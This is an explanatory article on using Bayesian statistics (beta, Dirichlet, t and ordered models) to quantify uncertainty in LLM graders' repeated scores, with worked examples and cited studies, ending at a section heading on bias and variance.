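# Bayesian uncertainty estimates for LLM grading from repeated scores

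## How an LLM grades, why its scores vary, and the statistics needed

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. An LLM grader is an LLM with instructions (a prompt) to score an answer. Teachers and researchers use LLM graders on exam answers, essays and programming exercises. AI developers use them to score the output of other models and usually call them "LLM judges". The term "autograder" covers both uses. The same grader often gives the same answer different scores on different runs. Bayesian statistics can estimate uncertainty from a handful of these scores, but it takes some care to work out what the uncertainty is about.

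### What goes in and what comes out

*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the grader's input as a triplet of the question, the rubric and the student's answer. The rubric lists the criteria for earning or losing points. Some prompts also include a few graded answers as examples. The LLM outputs text, usually a grade and the reasons for it.

Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, give the full prompt they used to grade introductory physics answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One question describes two frictionless water slides of equal height, one straight and one curved, and asks how the swimmers' speeds at the bottom compare. The rubric has three criteria, the first of which requires the student to mention either conservation of energy or the work-energy theorem. The prompt contains the problem,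 the rubric, grading requirements and the student's explanation. The model must reason about each criterion before marking it 1 or 0, with no half points, and finish with the three marks in a row, such as 1, 0, 1. A script extracts the marks and resends the same prompt if it finds none, which happened for 3–10% of responses. Each answer is sent in a separate call, so the model has no access to its earlier gradings.

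An LLM that judges model outputs works the same way. In *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the prompt contains a news article, a machine-written summary and a definition of coherence, and the model returns a score from 1 to 5. The statistics are the same whether a student or a machine wrote the answer. An item is one answer with its question and rubric, and a draw is the score from one run of the grader on that item.

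*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that without a rubric, scores inflate and different judges' scores diverge. Small changes in the rubric's wording also affect scores. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) describes a programming course whose rubric deducted a point unless the student "explicitly" mentioned division by zero. GPT-4o kept penalising students who had written some variant of "you cannot divide by 0", and 45% of the scores on that question were wrong. After the teachers changed the rubric to ask whether the student had "somehow" explained the point, 14% were wrong, although the grading models had also changed. An LLM grader is therefore defined by both its model and its prompt, including the rubric.

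### Why repeated scores differ

At each step the model computes a number for every token that could come next, turns these numbers into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the pick favours the likeliest token. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for a model that answers with a rating from 0 to 5. If $z_n$ is the model's number for the digit $n$, then at temperature $T$ the probability of that digit is

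$$p_n = \frac{e^{z_n/T}}{e^{z_0/T} + e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_5/T}}.$$

The spread of repeated scores depends partly on the temperature setting. If a grader can only write "pass" or "fail", and the odds of a pass are 4 to 1 at temperature 1, a pass has a probability of 80%. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, which raises the probability to 94%. Doubling it takes their square root, 2 to 1, which lowers the probability to 67%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely verdict approaches 100%. The grader's underlying preference is the same in every case, but the verdicts from ten runs at temperature 2 would disagree much more than those from ten runs at 0.5.

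If the score were always the first token of the reply, and the provider disclosed the probabilities, nobody would need to run the grader twice: one call would give the whole score distribution, meaning the probability of each possible score from a fixed grader and prompt. Most graders write out their reasoning first, and the reasoning is itself a product of sampling. One run may dwell on a phrase that satisfies the rubric, and another may pass over it. Writing $x$ for the item and $r$ for a possible chain of reasoning, the probability of a score $s$ is

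$$p(s \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(s \mid x, r),$$

a sum over every text the model might have written before the score. No one can compute that sum. Running the grader several times and counting the scores estimates it.

Scores often vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. *iRULER* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-4.1 on each essay at temperature 0, with an average within-essay standard deviation of 1.69 points on a 100-point scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the cause to how providers process requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different total. That difference is enough to change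 which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks, after which the two texts can diverge.

Users of recent models may not be able to change the temperature. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature a user sends. It documents the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's o3 requires a temperature of 1 (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). With such models, the provider fixes the amount of randomness, so the person grading can't use temperature to adjust the score distribution.

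Scores vary much more on some tasks than on others. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 30 responses five times each. The five verdicts were unanimous on 99.2% of 510 rubric criteria, all but about four. Each criterion was designed to test a single, self-contained point. When a grade depends on many verdicts, a change in one can be enough to change the grade. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, passes a submission only if every relevant part of its rubric passes. It therefore includes a check in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each judge the same 52 submissions four times.

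### From voting to uncertainty

Repeated scoring came into grading from work on mathematics problems. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write 40 solutions to the same problem and took the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on a set of grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, lead to the same answer more often than faulty ones do. A year later, in G-Eval, Liu and colleagues used repeated samples to calculate a mean score. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available, so they drew 20 scores at temperature 1 and weighted each score by how often it appeared. Later studies applied repeated scoring to student work. Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024), in *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of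 Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, graded each exam part ten times. Chen and Wan graded each answer five times, and *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* used twenty runs. These last two studies also used disagreement among the runs as a sign of which grades a human should check. Kortemeyer and Nöhl instead compared the average of the ten scores with the credit that a statistical model of the exam predicted for that student.

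A teacher, or a developer with a table of judge scores, therefore needs to know how far to trust an answer's grade given its $n$ scores.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a grader passes an answer on four runs out of five. Let $\theta$ be the probability that this grader, with this prompt, passes this answer on any one run. We can't observe $\theta$ directly, and a grader with $\theta = 0.5$ or $\theta = 0.95$ could produce four passes in five by chance. Bayesian inference assigns a probability to each possible value of $\theta$ and updates those probabilities using the scores.

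Bayes' rule is easiest to follow with only three candidate values. The prior is each candidate's probability before any scores are seen, here one third. The likelihood is the probability of the observed scores if that candidate were the true value. Multiplying each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is each candidate's probability after the scores are seen.

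| Candidate pass rate $\theta$ | Prior | Likelihood of four passes and a fail | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5⁴ × 0.5 = 0.0313 | 0.273 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.0819 | 0.716 |

The likelihoods are for one particular order of the five verdicts. Allowing any order multiplies each of them by 5 and leaves the posterior unchanged. The scores nearly rule out a pass rate of 0.2. They favour 0.8 over 0.5, but there is still a 27% probability that the pass rate is 0.5, which would mean the grader is in effect tossing a coin.

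In practice, $\theta$ can take any value between 0 and 1. With a prior that treats all these values as equally likely, the same multiplication gives a smooth curve, $30\,\theta^4(1-\theta)$, whose mean is 5/7, or about 0.71. A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end of this curve gives a 95% credible interval from 0.36 to 0.96, so the pass rate is still quite uncertain after five runs. Sixteen passes in twenty runs, the same proportion, would narrow the interval to between 0.58 and 0.92.

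The calculation assumes a flat prior and five runs that are independent once $\theta$ is fixed. Someone who knew that the grader's runs nearly always agreed would instead use a prior with most of its weight close to 0 and 1. Independence is a reasonable assumption for separate calls to an unchanged model, like those of Chen and Wan. It concerns only how the scores scatter around $\theta$, which is a property of the grader.

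### The next score, the long-run average and the correct grade

A grader's pass rate doesn't establish whether the answer deserves to pass. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) includes an example in which a judge scoring from 0 to 100 puts 60% of its probability on a score of 30 and 40% on a score of 40. The next score will be 30 or 40. Over thousands of runs, the mean score would approach the long-run average of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34, a score this judge never gives. The correct grade, meaning the one the answer ought to get, could be 34 or just as well 70, because the judge's probabilities don't determine it.

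With pass or fail verdicts, the long-run average is $\theta$. If the grader passes an answer in four of five runs, a flat prior gives a probability of 5/7 that it will pass the answer on the next run. This calculation doesn't estimate whether the answer meets the standard.

In classical test theory, as Kortemeyer and Nöhl summarise it, each test-taker has a "true score" from which the observed scores deviate through random error. The term can mislead when applied to repeated runs on one answer, because the "true score" would then be the model's long-run average, which can be far from the grade a competent human would give. Kortemeyer and Nöhl use a separate term, "grading validity", for whether the grading rules and the model's judgement are sound. More runs improve only the estimate of the model's average. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, states that "replication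 sharpens a biased number." *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) found that, for answers about music analysis, one prompting method gave highly similar scores from run to run but agreed less well with teachers than another method did.

The correct grade is also hard to pin down, because in practice it is a reference based on human grades, and researchers set that reference in different ways. Chen and Wan had two people grade independently, did not reconcile their grades, and counted a machine grade as a likely error only if it differed from both. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* used the score that the human graders, up to four of them, gave most often, and in a tie it counted any of the tied scores as correct. The same machine grade can therefore be right under one of these rules and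 wrong under the other.

### Words for checking an uncertainty

Coverage, calibration and discrimination measure the quality of uncertainty estimates. Coverage is how often intervals of a stated level contain the true value, so 95% intervals should contain it about 95% of the time. It depends on which value is treated as true. Intervals can cover the long-run average of the LLM's scores at the stated rate but miss the correct grade much more often. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct grades, so about 80% of grades with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well uncertainty values rank wrong grades above right ones.

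The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For grading, Li and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong grade has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. A grader that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every grade has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidences would not help a teacher with time to recheck ten answers choose which ten to check.

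## From repeated scores to a posterior for one answer

### Pass or fail verdicts

A prior is conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions. This makes Bayesian updating simplest, because the scores change only a few parameters. For a pass rate $\theta$, the conjugate family is the beta distribution. The density of Beta($a$, $b$) is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, so Beta(1, 1) is the flat prior used for the grader with four passes in five runs.

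If a grader passes an answer on $s$ of $n$ runs, the likelihood is $\theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}$. Multiplying prior by likelihood adds the exponents:

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1} \times \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s} = \theta^{a+s-1}(1-\theta)^{b+n-s-1}.$$

The result is Beta($a+s$, $b+n-s$). Each pass adds 1 to the first number and each fail adds 1 to the second. The posterior mean and variance are

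$$m = \frac{a+s}{a+b+n}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{m(1-m)}{a+b+n+1}.$$

Four passes and a fail turn Beta(1, 1) into Beta(5, 2), which has a mean of 5/7 and a standard deviation of 0.16. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior has the same effect as $a+b$ earlier runs of which $a$ were passes, so people often call $a$ and $b$ pseudo-counts.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this update in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* to estimate how often an AI system passes each prompt in a test set. On every run, the system writes a new response and a judge labels it. They note that if the judge is also random, $\theta$ describes the system and the judge together. When a grader scores one fixed answer repeatedly, all the randomness comes from the grader.

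### Rubric levels

Suppose the rubric has levels from 0 to $C$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the grader gives level $k$ on any one run. The conjugate prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It has one pseudo-count $\alpha_k$ for each level, and its density is proportional to the product of $p_k^{\alpha_k-1}$ over all levels. If the grader gives level $k$ $n_k$ times, the likelihood is the product of $p_k^{n_k}$ over all levels. The exponents add as before, so the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with counts $\nu_k = \alpha_k + n_k$. A uniform prior sets every $\alpha_k$ to 1.

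Most users want a single number rather than a set of probabilities. Give each level a weight $w_k$, which may simply be $k$. The grader's long-run average score on this answer is then $S = \sum_k w_k p_k$. To get its posterior, let $T$ be the sum of the counts $\nu_k$, and let $m_k = \nu_k / T$, which is the posterior mean of $p_k$. Under a Dirichlet distribution, $p_k$ has variance $m_k(1-m_k)/(T+1)$. The covariance of $p_j$ and $p_k$ is $-m_j m_k/(T+1)$, which is negative because the probabilities must add up to 1. Adding up these terms with their weights gives

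$$\mathrm{E}[S] = \sum_k w_k m_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[S] = \frac{1}{T+1}\left[\sum_k w_k^2 m_k - \Big(\sum_k w_k m_k\Big)^2\right].$$

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, derive these formulas in a more general form and call the method Bayes@N. They use it to rank language models, which in their experiments attempt each problem from several mathematics competitions 80 times. Bayes@N averages the weighted score over all the problems in a competition. Grading one answer repeatedly is the special case of a single problem, with gradings in place of attempts, so it lacks the reduction in uncertainty that comes from averaging over many problems.

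Take a rubric with levels 0 to 3 and ten draws on one answer: one 1, seven 2s and two 3s.

| Level | Draws | Prior count | Posterior count | Posterior mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.214 |

The posterior is Dirichlet(1, 2, 8, 3), with $T = 14$. The mean score is $(0 + 2 + 16 + 9)/14 = 1.93$. The average squared score is $(0 + 2 + 32 + 27)/14 = 4.36$, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves 0.638, the quantity in the square brackets. Dividing by $T + 1 = 15$ gives a variance of 0.0425 and a standard deviation of 0.21. A 95% credible interval for the long-run average is roughly 1.5 to 2.3.

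The 0.638 is also the posterior predictive variance of the next single score. Its square root, 0.80, is nearly four times the standard deviation of the long-run average, 0.21. If a school reports the average of many runs, 0.21 measures how precisely ten runs have determined that average, but if it reports the score from a single run, the relevant spread is 0.80.

The distinction matters in research on grading too. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) had two LLMs score each of 116 physics explanations ten times. In practice an LLM would score each text once, so the study treated the ten scores as a distribution of what that one run could produce. Treating all 1,160 scores from one model as separate observations in a single regression would have made the standard errors too small. The study instead pooled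 results from 1,000 replicate regressions so that its error bars included the randomness of one run.

The same posterior also describes the probability that the grader gives a score at or above a cut-off. This probability follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the combined counts for the levels on each side of the cut-off. Kher and colleagues use this property to reduce graded scores to the pass or fail case. In the example, levels 2 and 3 have a combined count of 11 and levels 0 and 1 have a combined count of 3, so the probability that the grader gives at least a 2 follows Beta(11, 3), with a mean of 0.79 and a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.95.

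### Scores from 0 to 100

A Dirichlet distribution can handle a 100-point scale by treating it as 101 levels, but a uniform prior then has the weight of 101 draws spread evenly over the scale. Ten scores of 85 would produce a posterior mean of only 53. One remedy is to group the scores into a few bands. Another is to treat the scores $y_1, \dots, y_n$ as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

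Let $\bar y$ be the average of the scores and $s^2$ their sample variance, which is the sum of squared deviations divided by $n-1$. The likelihood is proportional to

$$\sigma^{-n}\exp\left(-\frac{(n-1)s^2 + n(\bar y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If we knew $\sigma^2$ and used a flat prior for $\mu$, the posterior for $\mu$ would be normal, with mean $\bar y$ and variance $\sigma^2/n$. Since we don't know it, $\sigma^2$ needs a prior of its own. The conjugate choice is the scaled inverse chi-squared distribution, which acts like $\nu_0$ earlier observations with variance $s_0^2$. After the scores, it becomes a distribution of the same kind with $\nu_0 + n - 1$ observations and variance

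$$s_n^2 = \frac{\nu_0 s_0^2 + (n-1)s^2}{\nu_0+n-1}.$$

Averaging the normal posterior for $\mu$ over the possible values of $\sigma^2$ gives a Student's t distribution with $\nu_0+n-1$ degrees of freedom, centre $\bar y$ and scale $s_n/\sqrt{n}$. Its tails are heavier than a normal distribution's because a few scores don't determine the variance precisely. The next score follows a t distribution with the same centre and the larger scale $s_n\sqrt{1+1/n}$. A fully conjugate version also gives $\mu$ a prior centred at $m_0$ with the weight of $\kappa_0$ draws, which moves the centre to $(\kappa_0 m_0 + n\bar y)/(\kappa_0+n)$.

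Suppose five runs give 78, 82, 80, 85 and 80. The average is 81 and the sample variance is 7. With $\nu_0 = 0$, the 95% credible interval for the long-run average is 77.7 to 84.3, the same as the classical t-interval. The interval for the next score is much wider, from 73 to 89.

A grader's record on other answers can supply $s_0^2$. If we treat the within-essay standard deviation of 1.69 points from *iRULER* as worth four observations, the interval for the long-run average narrows to between 78.7 and 83.3. This prior is even more useful if all five scores are 80, because $s^2$ is then zero and the interval with $\nu_0 = 0$ has no width. With this prior, the interval runs from 78.8 to 81.2.

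The normal model fits poorly when scores are near the end of the scale. For example, scores of 100, 100, 99, 100 and 91 give an interval that reaches 102.9, past the top of the scale. The model also fits poorly when a grader alternates between two distant scores, because it puts the most probability on the gap between them. Grouping the scores into bands is safer in these cases.

### When every run agrees

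Ten passes in ten runs is a common result with a consistent grader. The usual standard error for a proportion $\hat p$ over $n$ runs, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is zero when $\hat p = 1$, which would imply that the pass rate is exactly 100%. An answer with a true pass rate of 0.95 would still pass all ten runs about 60% of the time, and each time this error bar would exclude the true rate.

The beta posterior gives a more sensible result. Ten passes update the Beta(1, 1) prior to Beta(11, 1), which has a mean of 11/12, or about 0.917. Its cumulative probability at $\theta$ is $\theta^{11}$, so the 95% interval runs from $0.025^{1/11}$ to $0.975^{1/11}$, or from about 0.715 to 0.998. This interval includes 0.75, so ten passes are still compatible with a grader that would fail the answer on a quarter of its runs.

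The collapse to zero is an extreme case of a general problem with small samples. The usual standard error relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the theorem are usually much too small when a test has few items, and recommends Bayesian intervals among the alternatives. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from randomly redrawing the observed scores many times. If all ten scores are passes, every redraw is also ten passes, so a bootstrap interval would have no width either. Both papers study samples of test items, but the same arithmetic applies to repeated runs on one answer.

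### How much the prior matters

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the average of the observed scores. The prior's weight is its total pseudo-count divided by the sum of that count and the number of draws. A uniform prior has one pseudo-count per level, so with ten draws its weight is 17% for a pass or fail verdict, 29% for a four-level rubric and 52% for a scale from 0 to 10. In the worked example, the ten scores average 2.1, the prior mean is 1.5, and the posterior mean is 1.93.

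A uniform prior builds in the assumption that the grader uses every level, so it isn't neutral. If all ten scores on the same rubric are 2, the posterior mean is 1.86, because the prior's hypothetical scores of 0 and 1 pull the mean down more than its hypothetical 3 pulls it up. A lighter prior, with a quarter of a draw on each level, raises the mean to 1.95. In the worked example, the lighter prior gives a mean of 2.05, a standard deviation of 0.18 and a next-score spread of 0.64. So part of the 0.80 spread under the uniform prior came from the weight that prior puts on levels the grader rarely or never used.

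For pass or fail verdicts, Kher and colleagues use a Beta(1, 1) prior when they know little in advance. They use Beta(0.5, 0.5) for a model's refusals of harmful requests, because they expect most refusal rates to be close to 0 or 1. Beta(0.5, 0.5) also suits a grader whose runs nearly always agree, like the one in *SWE Atlas*. After ten passes in ten runs, it gives a posterior mean of 0.955 and an interval that starts at 0.78, compared with 0.715 under Beta(1, 1).

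The choice of prior can matter far more for a question about a high threshold. Suppose a grader passes an answer in all five runs, and we want the probability that it would pass that answer at least 95% of the time. The probability is 27% under Beta(1, 1) but 89% under Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1. Five runs are too few to outweigh the prior. Kher and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they estimated how many of 27 web-search questions an AI agent would answer correctly more than 90% of the time. They tried five priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1). The average error of the count differed between priors by as much as 5.0 questions with two runs per question, and by as much as 3.3 with five.

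Earlier scores are a better basis for a prior than a convention. Bayes@N can use them by adding the counts from earlier runs to the prior. Hariri and colleagues tested this by simulating eight models and slightly changed successors, using the old models' results as priors for the new ones. The priors improved the ranking when there were few new runs, but a prior based on 16 old runs made it worse once there were more. A grader's old runs might come from the previous version of the model or the rubric, and a rewording can change scores a lot, so it is prudent to scale the old counts down. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set the strength and the centre of a prior separately. By default, their software for analysing raters uses a prior centred on a rater being right about 60% of the time, with the weight of eight observations.

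When people can't agree on a prior, they can use several. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recommends using a set of plausible priors, which produces a set of posteriors. Suppose the prior carries as much weight as two runs and its mean could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9. Ten passes in ten runs then give posterior means from 0.917 to 0.983. If a decision about the answer is the same across that range, the disagreement over the prior doesn't matter.

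### Pooling across answers

A teacher with a hundred answers and five runs on each has 500 verdicts from the same grader. Analysing each answer alone wastes what the other 99 reveal about how consistent the grader is. A hierarchical prior uses this information. It assumes that the answers' pass rates $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ come from a common Beta($a$, $b$), and estimates $a$ and $b$ from the whole set. For given $a$ and $b$, the probability of $s_i$ passes in $n$ runs on answer $i$ is

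$$P(s_i \mid a,b) = \binom{n}{s_i}\frac{B(a+s_i,\; b+n-s_i)}{B(a,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, the constant that makes the area under a beta curve equal 1. Multiplying these probabilities over all the answers gives the likelihood of $a$ and $b$. A quick method plugs in the values that maximise it. A fully Bayesian analysis gives $a$ and $b$ a prior too and averages over their posterior, which also accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates. Either way, each answer's own verdicts then update the shared prior as before.

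Suppose half of all verdicts are passes, and two runs disagree on 5% of answers. The symmetric beta distribution that matches these figures is about Beta(0.056, 0.056), with almost all its weight near 0 and 1. After one pass, it gives a 95% probability that a second run will also pass. The flat prior gives 67%, so for a grader this consistent it greatly overstates the chance that the second run will disagree.

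Statisticians call this partial pooling. It lies between no pooling, where every answer has its own unrelated pass rate, and complete pooling, where all answers share one. Pullin and colleagues describe the same options for pooling across raters, and cite simulations and examples in which the partly pooled model generally predicted better than the unpooled one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues pool only across related tasks, for example between coding in Python and coding in C++, but not between coding and law. By the same reasoning, answers to one exam question are better candidates for pooling than answers to different questions. Kher and colleagues treat every prompt as independent for simplicity and leave pooling to future work.

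In a classroom, pooling can let other students' results move a student's estimate from a likely fail to a likely pass. If most answers pass and the fitted prior is Beta(8, 2), an answer with two passes in five runs has a posterior mean of 0.67, compared with 0.43 under a flat prior. The pooled estimate may predict the grader's next score well, but it would be hard to defend as a reason for a grade. Using pooling only to estimate how much the grader varies, as in the essay variance example, avoids this problem.

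### Models that use the order of the grades

The Dirichlet model treats rubric levels as unordered labels, like colours. If an eleventh draw in the worked example were a 3, the estimated probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 would all shrink by the same factor, 14/15. A grader that has just given a 3 is surely more likely to give a 2 next time than a 0, but the model doesn't account for that. The order of the levels enters only at the end, through the weights $w_k$.

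Ordered models build it in from the start. They suppose that on each run the grader forms an impression of the answer on a hidden continuous scale, and that cutpoints divide the scale into the visible grades. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) writes the impression as the answer's quality plus random noise, and each cutpoint as the quality at which the judge becomes willing to give a certain score or higher. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the result is an ordered logit model. If it is normal, the result is an ordered probit. The two are nearly indistinguishable in practice, and the logistic version has simpler formulas. With $\eta$ for the centre of the impressions and $c_k$ for the cutpoint between levels $k$ and $k+1$,

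$$P(\text{score} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_k-\eta)}}.$$

With cutpoints at −2, 0 and 2 and $\eta = 1$, levels 0 to 3 have probabilities of 5%, 22%, 46% and 27%. Raising $\eta$ to 2 changes them to 2%, 10%, 38% and 50%. The single parameter $\eta$ controls all four probabilities, so a high score is evidence against the lowest level in particular. This makes ordered models efficient when there are few draws.

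Ten draws on one answer can't determine the cutpoints, because many combinations of $\eta$ and the cutpoints would fit equally well. The cutpoints have to be estimated from a larger set of graded answers, or assumed. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) estimate them together with the other quantities in a Bayesian ordered logit model of scores from 1 to 10. Ordered models have no conjugate prior, so the posterior has to be computed numerically. When the cutpoints are fixed, Kher and colleagues evaluate prior times likelihood on a fine grid of $\eta$ values, which takes no special software. When the cutpoints are unknown, they sample from the posterior by simulation.

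Estimated cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, but averaging rubric levels treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that leaderboards that average scores this way distort the effects they estimate, and that collecting more scores can't correct the error. A Bayes@N user can at least choose unequal weights. If levels 0 to 3 are worth 0, 40, 70 and 100 marks, the worked example gives a mean of 67.1 marks with a standard deviation of 6.6.

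An ordered model with a single hidden centre can only produce one cluster of grades. Graders sometimes produce two, for example when an ambiguous sentence earns full marks on one reading and none on another. Kher and colleagues show that the model's estimates can then be badly wrong. They had two LLM judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, rate the helpfulness of 100 responses from 1 to 5. Because they read each judge's score distributions from its token probabilities, they knew how many responses it would rate 5 more than 75% of the time. They then estimated this count from runs simulated from those distributions. With the Dirichlet model and runs directed to the most uncertain responses, 90% credible intervals contained the true count in 98–100% of simulations, so they were somewhat wider than necessary. For Gemma, whose scores for some responses clustered at both ends of the scale, the ordered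 probit intervals contained the true count in only 13–23% of simulations.

The Dirichlet model is therefore the safer default for a single answer with ten or more draws and a rubric of four or five levels. An ordered model is more useful when there are many answers with few draws each, as long as someone checks whether the raw scores form two clusters.

### Comparison with simple summaries

Most work on LLM grading uses a simpler measure than a posterior. Li and colleagues define a grade's uncertainty as any function of the repeated outputs that measures how much they vary. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) uses agreement among five runs as the grader's confidence in a yes or no verdict. For more than two levels, a common measure is the share of draws that match the most frequent score. Another is entropy, $-\sum_k \hat p_k \log_2 \hat p_k$, where $\hat p_k$ is the observed share of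 level $k$. Entropy is 0 when all draws agree and 2 bits when four levels come up equally often. In the worked example, the share is 70% and the entropy is 1.16 bits.

Neither figure depends on the number of draws. Five passes in five and fifty in fifty both have a share of 100% and an entropy of 0, but under a flat prior, the 95% posterior interval for the pass rate starts at 0.54 for five draws and 0.93 for fifty. With few draws, the observed entropy also tends to be too low. A grader with a pass rate of 0.9 has a true entropy of 0.47 bits, but five runs will all agree 59% of the time, giving an observed entropy of 0. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) estimates a judge's score probabilities from the frequencies of sampled ratings, so any level missing from the sample gets a probability of zero, whereas a Dirichlet posterior would give it a positive probability.

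Share and entropy also don't depend on how far apart the scores are. Seven 3s, two 0s and one 1 have the same share and entropy as the worked example. But with a uniform prior, the posterior standard deviation of the mean score is 0.32, compared with 0.21 in the worked example, and the next-score spread is 1.25, compared with 0.80. A disagreement between zero and full marks matters more to a student than one between neighbouring levels, and of these measures only the posterior for the weighted score reflects the difference.

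For pass or fail verdicts with the same number of runs on every answer, the posterior standard deviation under a symmetrical prior rises steadily as the split gets closer to even. It therefore ranks the answers in the same order as the share of the majority verdict or the entropy. Hariri and colleagues prove a related result, that with a uniform prior the posterior mean always ranks models in the same order as the plain average. A teacher who only wants to sort answers by how much the grader's verdicts disagree can count votes. The posterior is useful for putting a probability on a statement about the grader, comparing answers with different numbers of runs, and deciding whether to run the grader again. Experiments are needed to show how well any of these measures picks out wrong grades.

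### How quickly the interval narrows

With a flat prior and draws that are independent given the grader, the prompt and the answer, the interval for the grader's pass rate narrows as follows.

| Runs | 95% interval if 80% pass | 95% interval if all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
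| 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.96 to 1.00 |

When the verdicts are split, the width eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many runs. Going from 50 runs to 100 narrows it only from 0.22 to 0.16. When the verdicts are unanimous, it shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to $1/n$. The upper ends in the last column are just below 1 before rounding.

Rubric scores behave the same way. Forty draws in the proportions of the worked example (four 1s, twenty-eight 2s and eight 3s) reduce the standard deviation of the mean score from 0.21 to 0.095. The standard deviation of the next score falls only from 0.80 to 0.64, and would settle at 0.54 with unlimited draws in those proportions. More draws also narrow the uncertainty about the correct grade more slowly than the interval for the grader's average, because draws from the same grader are correlated evidence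 about the correct grade.

Split and unanimous answers need very different numbers of runs, so giving every answer the same number wastes runs. Because a posterior can be updated after every run, Kher and colleagues use it to choose where the next run should go. For each item, their algorithm calculates how much one more run should reduce the uncertainty in an overall count, such as the number of items with a pass rate above 0.9, and then runs the item with the largest expected reduction. With the two helpfulness judges and the Dirichlet model, this matched the accuracy of an even allocation with 81–88% fewer runs. The saving disappeared in a test of refusals where nearly every item behaved alike and the threshold was 0.95, since almost all the items needed many runs to show that they were above it. Bayesian intervals remain valid when earlier scores decide where the next run goes. Standard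 confidence intervals generally assume a number of runs fixed in advance, so a teacher who reruns the grader until the scores look settled can't rely on them.

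## What the credible interval describes

Scoring the same answer more times with the same prompt and model narrows the credible interval around the grader's long-run average score for that answer. The formulas for the interval don't include the correct grade, so any conclusion about the correct grade requires a further assumption about how it relates to the score distribution.

### Bias and variance

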